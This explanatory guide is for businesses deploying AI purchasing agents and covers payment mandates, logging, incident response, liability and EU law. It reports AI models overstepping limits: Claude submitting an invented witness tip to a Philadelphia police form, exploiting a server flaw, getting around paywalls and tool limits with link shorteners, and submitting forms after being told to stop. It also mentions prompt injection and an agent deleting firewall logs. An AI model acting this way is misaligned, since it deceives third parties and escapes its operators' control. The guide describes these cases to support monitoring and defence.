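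A mandate does not show that the agent chose well. The AP2 documentation acknowledges that prompt injection could steer an agent to a poor product, and the protocol relies on the user's conditions to limit the loss. For example, an agent told to spend up to €2,000 at Harlow could still spend it all on the wrong bearings.

In a company purchase, a mandate can prove that Lindt consented without proving that the manufacturer allows Lindt to spend that much. Version 0.2 also doesn't cover delegation between shopping agents, so it would not record the purchasing agent passing the job to another agent. The manufacturer has to check Lindt's spending authority and any such delegation before the agent asks for a mandate.

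### How the alternatives differ

Several other schemes are often listed beside AP2, although they do different jobs:

| Scheme | What it does | What a deployer should check |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Records what the user authorised and links it to a purchase | Who signs, and who enforces the budget |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | Connects an AI assistant to a merchant's checkout and to payment through Stripe | What record of the buyer's confirmation we can obtain |
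| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | Helps a merchant verify that a request comes from a genuine agent | What separately proves that a person approved the purchase |
| x402 | Makes payments in cryptocurrency | Who can refund a mistaken payment |

The descriptions of the OpenAI and Visa schemes are based on *Protocol Deep Dive*, which compares them with an early version of AP2, so deployers should check the current documents before choosing a scheme. The distinction between identity and consent still matters, because a merchant may be certain that the manufacturer's agent sent an order but have no evidence that anyone at the manufacturer wanted it.

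x402 can work together with AP2. AP2 records the authorisation, and x402 is one way to move the money, as a card would be. Using x402 alone leaves the manufacturer to keep its own proof of approval.

AP2 can also be an optional part of a larger shopping system. When active, the Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026) requires signed terms from the merchant and signed mandates from the buyer's platform. A shop that advertises support for the protocol might not have turned on the extension, so the buyer should ask.

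The manufacturer may not yet be able to use any of these schemes for most of its purchases. It pays invoices by bank transfer after delivery, but AP2 starts from an online checkout, and the AP2 documentation still lists real-time bank transfers as a future addition. For now, the payments server can apply the same kinds of limits itself: named payees, a maximum for each payment, a weekly total and an expiry date. The manufacturer can try AP2 on small card purchases from online shops, where a wrong order costs little and the merchant accepts returns.

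## Recording what agents do, noticing faults and responding

Suppose an update makes the purchasing agent confuse packs of ten with single bearings in one order out of 50. A foreman asks for 20 bearings, and the agent orders 20 packs. At €4.10 a bearing, the order costs €820 instead of €82, which is still below the €2,000 threshold for a buyer's approval. The payment check passes too, because the invoice matches the order. To find the mistake, someone has to compare a record of what the foreman asked for with a record of what the agent did.

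### What to record for each tool call

The NSA recommends logging every call to a tool or model, with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic fingerprint of the result. MCP offers only basic guidance on logs, and the agency reports that many implementations keep none or record very little. The manufacturer therefore has to specify its own. An entry for one of the faulty orders might read:

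| Field | Entry | What it helps staff find out |
|---|---|---|
| User | Lindt, passing on a foreman's request | Who wanted the order |
| Agent | Purchasing agent 3.2, with the versions of its model and standing instructions | Whether the fault began with an update |
| Server and tool | Contracts server 2.7, `create_order`, fingerprint of the tool's definition | Whether the tool had changed |
| Parameters | Harlow Bearings, part B-204, 20 packs | Exactly what the agent requested |
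| Authority | Token number 8812, scope `orders:create` | Which permission to revoke |
| Approval | None required, under the €2,000 rule | Which rule let the order through |
| Result | Order 5163 created, fingerprint of the reply | Whether the action took effect |
| Trace identifier | 7c1e…f7b4 | Which other steps belong to this order |

The log should also include refused and failed calls, since a series of refused payments may be the first sign of an attack. Both the host and the server need to keep records. If a connection breaks, the host's log shows that the agent sent an order, but only the server's log shows whether the order went through.

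To understand a wrong or manipulated decision, investigators also need the text the model was working from, such as the foreman's request or a supplier's invoice. They can ask the agent why it ordered packs, but the model writes that answer afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the saved text.

### Following one order through several systems

A single order produces entries in several logs. The `id` in an MCP message identifies only one request, but every system that handles the order can record the same trace identifier.

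The July 2026 version of MCP settled the field names for passing this identifier along, using an existing web standard. The client adds a line like this to the `_meta` part of a tool call:

```
"traceparent": "00-7c1e9a40b2d34f6e8a5510c3d9e2f7b4-3fa1c2d4e5b60718-01"
```

The first two digits give the format's version. The long number identifies the whole order, the shorter one identifies the step that made this call, and the last two digits indicate whether the caller is recording the trace. An order then leaves a trail like this:

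1. The host creates the long number when Lindt makes the request.
2. The client sends it to the contracts server with the number of the current step.
3. The contracts server logs both numbers and gives its own work a new step number.
4. If the contracts server checks a credit limit in the accounting service, it passes on the long number and its own step number.
5. The accounting service logs them, so monitoring software can later arrange all the steps as a tree.

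The contracts server's token doesn't identify Lindt to the accounting service, but the manufacturer can use the trace to connect the lookup with Lindt's request. The accounting service shouldn't use the trace to decide what to allow, because any caller can write any number into the trace field.

Servers don't have to pass on the identifier, and if one drops it, the identifier no longer links later log entries to earlier ones. The manufacturer can check for this by placing an order in a test account and searching every log for that order's identifier. Many tracing systems also keep only a sample of traces, because engineers use them mainly to find slow services. The manufacturer should therefore keep a separate, complete record of who ordered what.

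The manufacturer normally can't trace what happens inside Harlow Bearings' systems. Its purchasing agent can send a trace identifier with an A2A request, but Harlow's systems may ignore it or start a new trace. Even if they keep the identifier, the manufacturer has no access to Harlow's logs, so its own record has nothing between the request it sent and the reply it received.

The A2A task number, which both companies have, is the best way to link their records. The manufacturer should log it with the message, the reply and a copy of the Agent Card in use at the time. Its contract can also require Harlow, the supplier, to keep its records for an agreed period and produce those for a given task. The manufacturer would still rely on Harlow to produce complete and honest records.

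### Protecting the log and the people in it

An agent that can delete its own log can erase the evidence of a mistake, as in the joint guidance's example of the agent that cleared firewall logs. The manufacturer can send log entries to storage where they can be added but not changed, under an account the agent can't use.

Each entry can also contain a fingerprint of the one before it. If someone alters entry 300, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 301. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so the manufacturer should send the latest one to a separate system every day.

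Exact parameters can include names, bank details and the text of private emails. The log should never contain a working access token, because the token's ID number is enough for an investigation. A fingerprint of a result hides the text, but when there are few possible values, such as likely prices, someone could compute the fingerprint of each one and see which matches.

One way to balance privacy against evidence is to keep the short entries longer than the full emails and documents, and to let only a few investigators read the full text. The saved text may also contain hostile instructions, so if the manufacturer uses a language model to search its logs for faults, that model should only be able to raise alerts.

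If each order takes 25 tool calls, the agent makes 5,000 calls a month. At 10 kilobytes per entry, that comes to about 50 megabytes, so the manufacturer can easily keep every entry, but finding the few that matter is harder.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by the company's Claude models on other organisations' systems:

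- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic did not name any of the organisations, partly at their request. It did notify each agency and brief the White House.

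The Philadelphia Police Department published its own account. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model involved was Claude Haiku 4.5, which was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information about open homicide cases.

The model filled in the form for a real case with an account from an invented witness, leaving the name and contact fields blank. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) quotes the message, which began "I may have information regarding this case" and described seeing someone near a street named on the page.

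| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it and shuts down the testing process | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 8 October | The two sides meet, and police find the tip in their records | 82 |
| 9 October | Both publish accounts | 83 |

The tip reached the department's records, but its email system had marked the notification as spam, and nobody forwarded the tip to investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that police saw no sign of a breach of their systems but called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Police said their safeguards had limited the effect, but that this did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as someone who knew about a homicide.

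Anthropic said it told the police as soon as it had finished its technical review. Novaknown objects that the company knew enough on 28 September to shut the test down. The objection is fair, because a first warning needs only the date, the website and the text of the tip, and the other findings can follow. But most of the delay came in the 72 days before anyone at Anthropic noticed. The company could still find the tip because it had kept the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone six weeks before anyone noticed.

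Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. Nothing on Anthropic's side stopped the submission in Philadelphia, where the police department's spam filter and review rules limited its impact.

None of the accounts of the tip describes an attacker. An ordinary test task and a live form were enough to put a false witness statement into police records. Fortune reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That description fits the tip poorly because no restriction blocked the model. Anthropic's more specific explanation is that Claude seems to have been producing example content, but the police form had no means of separating examples from real statements.

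The test instructions told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive". They did not forbid submitting forms, so the model had to judge which submissions were destructive. Clearer wording would probably have helped, but not every time. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Novaknown quotes the company as saying Claude submitted the form several times anyway, because it expected another confirmation page.

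A deployer can enforce such a limit in software by blocking form submissions except on approved sites. Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to The Straits Times, the suspension will last until the company confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic is also changing how it trains its models.

The published accounts omit how many tests ran without trouble, so a deployer can't calculate an error rate from them. Few companies send agents to random websites, but many let them write to customers, suppliers and public offices, who can't see the agent's log. The police could not have traced the tip to Anthropic by themselves because the contact fields were blank. The manufacturer's agent should include the company's name and a monitored contact address in every message it sends.

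### How soon the manufacturer would notice

In the example, the pack-size fault affects one order in 50, and each faulty order costs €738 too much. The total cost depends on how long the fault lasts.

| Time until someone notices | Orders placed | Faulty orders, on average | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working day | 10 | 0.2 | €148 |
| One week | 50 | 1 | €738 |
| One month | 200 | 4 | €2,952 |
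| Two months | 400 | 8 | €5,904 |

A delay also makes each mistake harder to undo. The manufacturer can probably cancel yesterday's order, but Harlow will have delivered most of the orders from the past two months.

Random checks may take a long time to reveal a fault this rare. If a buyer reviews 20 of the 200 orders each month, the sample has only a 35% chance of including any of the four faulty ones. After two months, the chance is about 57%.

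Ordinary software can check every order instead, for example by comparing the quantity with the part's past orders. Suppose this check flags 90% of faulty orders and 5% of sound ones. It would raise about 13 alerts a month, three or four of them for faulty orders, and a buyer could look into them all. If a similar check flagged 5% of all 5,000 tool calls, people would soon stop reading the 250 alerts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related problem, in which some flawed training environments stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

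The NSA recommends watching for repeated or malformed requests, failed authorization and unexpected tool calls, and sending the logs to the organisation's existing security monitoring. These alerts would help reveal an attacker or a broken client, but they would miss the pack-size fault because every call is valid. The purchasing department therefore has to help decide what counts as suspicious.

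Searching records after an incident is harder when an organisation has many of them. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access, and these contained a fourth incident.

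The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that were flagged. The wider search found no other incident as severe. A deployer can do the same, running a quick check on every transcript and then reviewing the flagged ones more closely. The check should cover agents that supposedly have no internet access, because a wrong setting may have given it to them.

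Before these incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It makes sense for the manufacturer to block a payment to an unknown account, while an order for an unusual quantity can wait for a buyer to review it.

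### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

When the first alert arrives, staff may not know whether a bug or an attacker caused it. The first three steps are worth taking in either case, since buyers can place ten orders a day by hand.

1. Stop the agent. Any buyer should be able to do this at any hour, without waiting for the vendor. Servers may still be working on long jobs, so staff should cancel those by their task numbers and list any half-finished orders.
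2. Revoke its tokens, including the refresh tokens.
3. Cut its connections. A block at the gateway prevents the agent from using a revoked token that some server still accepts. Staff also have to stop any local servers, whose messages the gateway can't see, and block A2A requests to suppliers.
4. Preserve the records. Someone should copy the logs, the text the model was working from, the settings and the tool definitions before anyone reinstalls or updates the agent. Some systems delete an agent's workspace when it stops, which is another reason to store the log elsewhere from the start.
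5. Tell the services and people affected. Harlow needs the order numbers and the correct quantities, and the payment company needs to know about any payment to hold. A short first message on the same day is more useful to them than a complete account nine days later, whether or not the law requires a report.
6. Reverse what can be reversed. Staff should do this themselves, because the agent might repeat its mistake. If the fault has lasted two months and Harlow has already delivered six of the eight orders, the manufacturer can cancel two and ask to return 1,080 surplus bearings. It can't take back confidential text that someone has already read.
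7. Retest the agent before restarting it.

The manufacturer should practise the first three steps with a test agent and time them, so that it finds any delays before a real incident. For example, stopping the agent might take four hours because only one administrator has the password.

The manufacturer starts by retesting the eight requests that went wrong, but passing those shows only that the vendor has fixed the known cases. If the fault still affected one order in 50, a test of 20 other orders would miss it about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). The manufacturer needs about 150 orders without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 50, by the same rule of thumb it used for its first 400 orders. It can replay old requests for this test, including plenty for parts that come in packs.

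The replay must not reach real suppliers. Anthropic's false tip and the earlier break-ins both came from tests. In the break-ins, a wrong setting gave Claude internet access after its instructions had said it had none. Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it found were real. It now asks the organisations that run cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models to check that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, and to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of statements about the environment. It also asks them to confirm that each task is possible, because agents often look for another way when it isn't. The manufacturer could test for this by making a supplier unavailable and checking that the agent stops and reports the problem.

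Deployers can restart activities in stages. Anthropic resumed its cybersecurity evaluations once the new monitor was in place, but kept some high-risk training environments paused until someone could review them by hand. The manufacturer could restore price lookups first. The agent would then return to drafting orders for a buyer to create, and its count of 400 drafts without a serious error would restart from zero.

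## Who is legally responsible for what an agent does

Harlow Bearings has delivered six of the purchasing agent's eight faulty orders, which leaves the manufacturer with 1,080 bearings it never wanted. If Harlow won't take them back, somebody has to absorb the €4,428 they cost.

Most advice on managing agents does not settle who is legally responsible for what an agent does. The NSA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre publish recommendations, and MCP is a voluntary standard, whereas statutes and contracts are binding. Voluntary guidance can still matter in court, because a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care may look at what security agencies recommended at the time.

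### When software makes the contract

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else and can commit them to a contract. An AI agent is not a person, so nobody can sue it, and courts generally treat what it does as the act of whoever uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, recognises contracts between "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed the terms. The manufacturer therefore can't get out of an order just because no buyer saw it.

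Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent makes a mistake. Under the 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade-law commission, an automated system's action counts as the action of the party using it. But the other party can't rely on an action if it knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected that action. The model law has no force until a country enacts it, but two companies can write the same rule into their contract.

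An agent's statements can also cost its deployer money. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had told to apply for a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website said this was not allowed. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision, on a small claim worth about C$800 with interest and fees, does not bind other courts.

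California has put a similar principle into statute. Since January 2026, defendants there who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In August 2026, a US appeals court found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for agents, in a passage quoted by the EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case.

### Who can claim for the surplus bearings

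Harlow has the strongest claim. It received orders in the proper form, at the agreed price, from an agent that the manufacturer had authorised to place them. The manufacturer's best defence is that Harlow should have noticed the mistake. This defence would be weak for the first order of 20 packs, since customers sometimes stock up. It would be stronger if the manufacturer had bought about 20 single bearings at a time for years, and stronger still for anything Harlow shipped after hearing about the fault.

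The manufacturer can then seek compensation from its agent vendor, whose update caused the fault. If the vendor charges €500 a month and its contract caps its liability at three months' fees, the manufacturer could recover at most €1,500. It might recover less if the order tool on its own contracts server had a "quantity" field with no unit, because the vendor could blame part of the mistake on the missing unit.

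The manufacturer has no contract with the model developer. If the language model was at fault, the manufacturer would have to sue the developer for negligence, and many legal systems restrict such claims when the only loss is financial. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates individuals for injuries and damage to their property, not companies for surplus stock. In practice, the manufacturer would claim against the vendor, and the vendor might claim against the developer.

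The positions are reversed if Harlow's agent mistakenly quotes €0.41 a bearing instead of €4.10 and the purchasing agent accepts. Harlow would have to honour the price unless the manufacturer should have noticed the error, and a price 90% below the last one is hard to miss. If the manufacturer's software flagged the quote and nobody acted, the log of that flag would help Harlow's case.

### What the EU AI Act requires of a deployer

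The EU AI Act, as quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. This definition covers the manufacturer but not someone who has an AI assistant buy a birthday present.

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's rules on AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. A deployer's duties depend mainly on whether the system is high-risk. A system is high-risk if it acts as a safety component of certain regulated products or serves a sensitive use on the Act's list, which includes recruitment but not buying bearings.

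Suppose the manufacturer buys a second agent to shortlist job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what the manufacturer would have to do:

| Duty | What it means for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | If they cover only shortlisting, don't use the agent to set salaries |
| Assign human oversight | Choose recruiters with the training and authority to overrule it |
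| Check the input data it controls | Make sure the data are relevant and representative enough |
| Monitor the agent | If it may pose a risk, suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities |
| Report serious incidents | Tell the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authorities |
| Keep logs for at least six months | This covers only logs under the manufacturer's control |
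| Inform people | Tell affected staff and their representatives before use, and tell applicants that the agent is assessing them |

The limit on the logging duty matters because agent vendors often hold the logs. A manufacturer that can't retrieve them may comply with the Act but have no evidence when an applicant complains.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act's transparency rules, however, have applied since 2 August 2026. If an agent is meant to deal with people, its provider must design it so that those people know they are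 dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This rule covers a purchasing agent that writes to a supplier's sales staff.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must assess whether the system complies with the Act, document how it works and manage its risks. A company that builds its own agent may be both provider and deployer, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* points out, and the model developer's compliance work does not cover the agent.

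Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

Connecting a new tool does not by itself make the manufacturer a provider. If the purchasing agent gains a tool for checking stock levels, its purpose is still to buy parts. But if the manufacturer connects it to personnel records and has it rank applicants for a warehouse job, the purpose has changed, and the manufacturer has probably become a provider.

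Legal responsibility also depends on how the vendor describes the agent. If a vendor advertises an agent as suitable for any business task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses such as recruitment, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. The vendor would then be the provider of a high-risk system. Excluding these uses only in the terms of service wouldn't help a vendor whose marketing promotes them.

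If the vendor clearly ruled out high-risk uses, the manufacturer would become the provider and might have to manage without the vendor's help. The first provider normally has to give the new one technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, but Article 25 lifts that duty when the first provider has specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

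Adding a tool to an agent that is already high-risk may be a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A web search tool that lets the recruitment agent look up applicants' private lives would probably count, but a calendar tool that the vendor has already assessed would not. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the think tank CERRE advises companies to anticipate which changes would trigger new duties.

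Dividing the work among several agents does not avoid the rules, because the Commission's draft treats linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system. The draft isn't binding. The Commission is due to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked*, and is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### Sending personal data to servers and other agents

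Even an order for bearings can contain personal data, such as the foreman's name, a sales representative's email address or a self-employed supplier's bank account. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) therefore applies to the purchasing agent even though the agent isn't high-risk.

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For the purchasing agent, this is the manufacturer. The mail provider and the agent vendor are normally processors, which handle data on the controller's behalf. The manufacturer needs a contract with each processor that requires it to act only on the manufacturer's instructions, protect the data, and delete or return the data when the service ends. The contract must also control the processor's use of subcontractors, which often include the model developer. The developer receives whatever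 enters the model's context, which may be a whole email when the agent needed only a part number.

Harlow uses the data it receives for its own sales, so it is normally a controller in its own right. The manufacturer needs a lawful reason to send personal data to Harlow's agent and may send only what the purpose requires. The fixed fields that keep hostile text out of the purchasing agent also help limit the personal data sent, since a part number and a quantity don't identify anyone.

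Data that leave the European Economic Area need a recognised safeguard, such as an EU decision that the destination protects them adequately or standard contract clauses. The manufacturer therefore has to ask each server operator where it stores the data.

In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said that organisations remain responsible for the data-protection compliance of the agents they develop or deploy. It also warned against defining an agent's purpose too broadly. "Helping the purchasing department" would cover almost any use of a supplier's emails, while "matching invoices to orders" would cover few.

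*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that providers start by listing an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A deployer can use the same list. The manufacturer's registry already has most of this information and lacks only the types of personal data, the recipients and the countries.

### May an agent use someone else's website?

Suppose the manufacturer also wants its agent to buy gloves and packing tape on Amazon. Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves. Amazon (2025) cited these conditions in an October letter to Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome and demanded that it stop.

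Amazon then sued under US and Californian anti-hacking laws. On 9 March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site. In the court's view, Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, whatever the customers had allowed. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed this on 4 August because of how the assistant works, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains:

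1. The user asks the assistant to find a product.
2. The assistant sends Perplexity's servers pictures of the page in the user's browser.
3. Those servers return instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser on the user's computer carries them out.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. On 10 September the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

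This ruling offers deployers little reassurance. It helps the company that built the assistant by treating the user as the one who enters the site, and a manufacturer that sends its agent to Amazon is in the user's position. The judges noted that the result could differ for a more autonomous agent, or for one whose maker's servers communicate directly with the site, and many business agents run on a vendor's servers and contact websites from there. The judges also decided only whether Amazon was likely to win under the anti-hacking laws, and they left contract and tort claims open. Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

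Amazon has since turned to those terms. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the assistant. Users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed", which suggests that Amazon may hold the customer responsible as well as Meta. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that also relies on contract law. Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a statement contradicted by Perplexity's own servers. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking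 Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

Amazon can already refuse an agent without winning a lawsuit, whatever the district court decides. The manufacturer should read a website's terms before sending its agent there, have the agent identify itself, and get written permission if the terms are unclear. A supplier that offers an MCP server or publishes an Agent Card has at least invited agents to connect, subject to any terms it sets.

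### What the contracts should settle

For a high-risk system, Article 25 requires the provider and whoever supplies its tools, models or services to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs to comply. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. People who publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so a provider that relies on an unofficial MCP server from GitHub has to comply without any promise of help.

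The purchasing agent isn't high-risk, so the manufacturer and its suppliers can agree on whatever terms they like. With invented deadlines, they might look like this:

| Subject | Agent vendor | Server operator | Harlow, for its remote agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 30 days' notice of a new model, and a chance to test it | 30 days' notice of a change to any tool | Notice before it changes its signing key or what its agent may agree to |
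| Logs | Kept for 12 months, with export on request | A record of every call, naming the agent and the user | Records of any task within five working days |
| Security | Warning of a breach within 24 hours | The same, and tokens revoked within an hour | The same, and a list of other agents that receive requests |
| Liability | A cap of at least 12 months' fees | Refund of payments that its server duplicates | A rule for mistaken prices and quantities |
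| Exit | Return of settings and logs, then deletion | Return of records and cancellation of tokens | Completion or cancellation of open tasks |

The rule for mistaken quantities could save the most money. If Harlow had agreed to query any order more than three times the usual size, it would have stopped the first order for 20 packs, ten times what the foreman wanted. Harlow would also avoid a dispute over returned goods.

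A small manufacturer may have to accept a large vendor's standard terms, and for many public servers there is nobody to negotiate with. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability. If an unofficial server duplicates a payment, the manufacturer will probably have no claim against the volunteer who wrote it, which is one more reason to prefer a server that the payment company runs.

### Is it fair to hold deployers responsible?

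The manufacturer did not write the update that confused packs with single bearings, and it couldn't examine the model. A2A hides the internals of Harlow's agent by design. It seems harsh to make a company pay for components it can't inspect, especially if it is too small to negotiate better terms. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably can't currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. If so, the main fault lies with whoever put such an agent on the market.

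But Harlow can inspect the model even less than the manufacturer can. It doesn't know which vendor or model the manufacturer uses, and if "the model did it" were a defence, Harlow would have to sue a company it has never dealt with. The manufacturer also chose to let an agent place orders, which saves its buyers time. It could have limited order quantities without knowing anything about the model.

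This is a convincing reason for the manufacturer to pay Harlow, but not for it to bear the whole loss in the end. The vendor was in the best position to test the update, yet the €1,500 cap leaves the manufacturer with two-thirds of the cost of the vendor's mistake. The AI Act does little to correct this for agents that are not high-risk, so the manufacturer has to rely on its contract. A cap of 12 months' fees, or €6,000, would have covered the full €4,428. If a fault like this happened once every two years, the higher cap would be worth about €122 a month to the manufacturer, or roughly a quarter of the vendor's monthly fee.

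## What official guidance covers and what guidance on agent protocols still needs

If the manufacturer searches for official advice on a purchasing agent that uses MCP and A2A, it will find one detailed government document on MCP, several on agents in general, and very little on A2A.

### The main documents compared

None of these documents binds a private company. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies describe their joint guidance as general material, not legal advice, and the NSA offers its MCP information sheet "as is". NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is only a concept paper. But voluntary standards can become requirements later. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) pointed out that institutions that respond early to NIST's consultations may help shape standards before these influence procurement requirements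 and supervisory actions. A large customer could then require the manufacturer to meet those standards as a condition of purchase.

| Document | Date | Written for | Protocols named | Main question left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from six agencies | End of April 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Neither MCP nor A2A | How do the principles apply to a particular protocol? |
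| NSA's information sheet | May 2026 | Organisations that use MCP in production or where the stakes are high | MCP, in its November 2025 version | Which concerns remain under the current version? |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Launched February 2026 | Industry and standards bodies | None in the launch announcement | When will deployers get finished guidelines? |
| NIST's identity concept paper | February 2026 | Organisations that manage agents' access | MCP | How should a company treat other companies' agents? |

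The joint guidance covers agents from design to daily operation, and the NSA refers readers to it for agents in general. The NSA wrote its own sheet as part of its work to protect US national security systems and defence contractors, but most of the concerns in it apply equally to companies outside defence. Neither document explains what to do about a remote agent that the deployer's agent reaches over A2A.

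Other organisations have published guidance on parts of the same subject. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations deploying agents, whether they build or buy them, limit an agent's powers in advance, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and inform end users. The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, has a guide that applies its general security controls to MCP. The guide will mainly help companies that already use those controls. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) is industry guidance on one part of the problem, managing agents' identities and access.

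OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, has a top-ten list for language models and a newer one for agents. The six agencies recommend OWASP's work for threat modelling but caution that the language-model list may miss attacks unique to agents. The manufacturer can use a list of risks to check whether it has overlooked something, but the list doesn't establish whether the manufacturer, its vendor or a server operator should act.

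### What NIST has published so far

NIST launched its initiative on 17 February 2026 with three aims: industry-led standards, community-maintained open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's publications since then, some of which are not formally part of the initiative, include more questions and drafts than finished instructions.

The identity project has attracted the most interest. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the project's concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In the concept paper, NIST asks companies what support they see for new protocols such as MCP and how agents differ from other software. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists MCP and OAuth among the standards under consideration, but not A2A. It also notes that the project does not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, though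 later stages may. The project could therefore help the manufacturer give its purchasing agent an identity, but not decide how far to trust an unfamiliar supplier's agent.

In August, NIST used the responses for a blog post on weak identity practices and concluded that many of the problems have existed in identity management for decades, and that companies should build on existing standards. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. Between the two posts, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing access tokens to attackers. The manufacturer can use these guidelines now, because a stolen token works the same way whether an agent or an ordinary program was using it.

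Specific controls for agents will take longer. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* project adapts the institute's catalogue of security controls to particular uses, including a single agent and several agents working together. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025. By 20 October 2026, the project page offered an outline for systems that make predictions, but no overlay for agents. The single-agent overlay would probably suit the manufacturer best.

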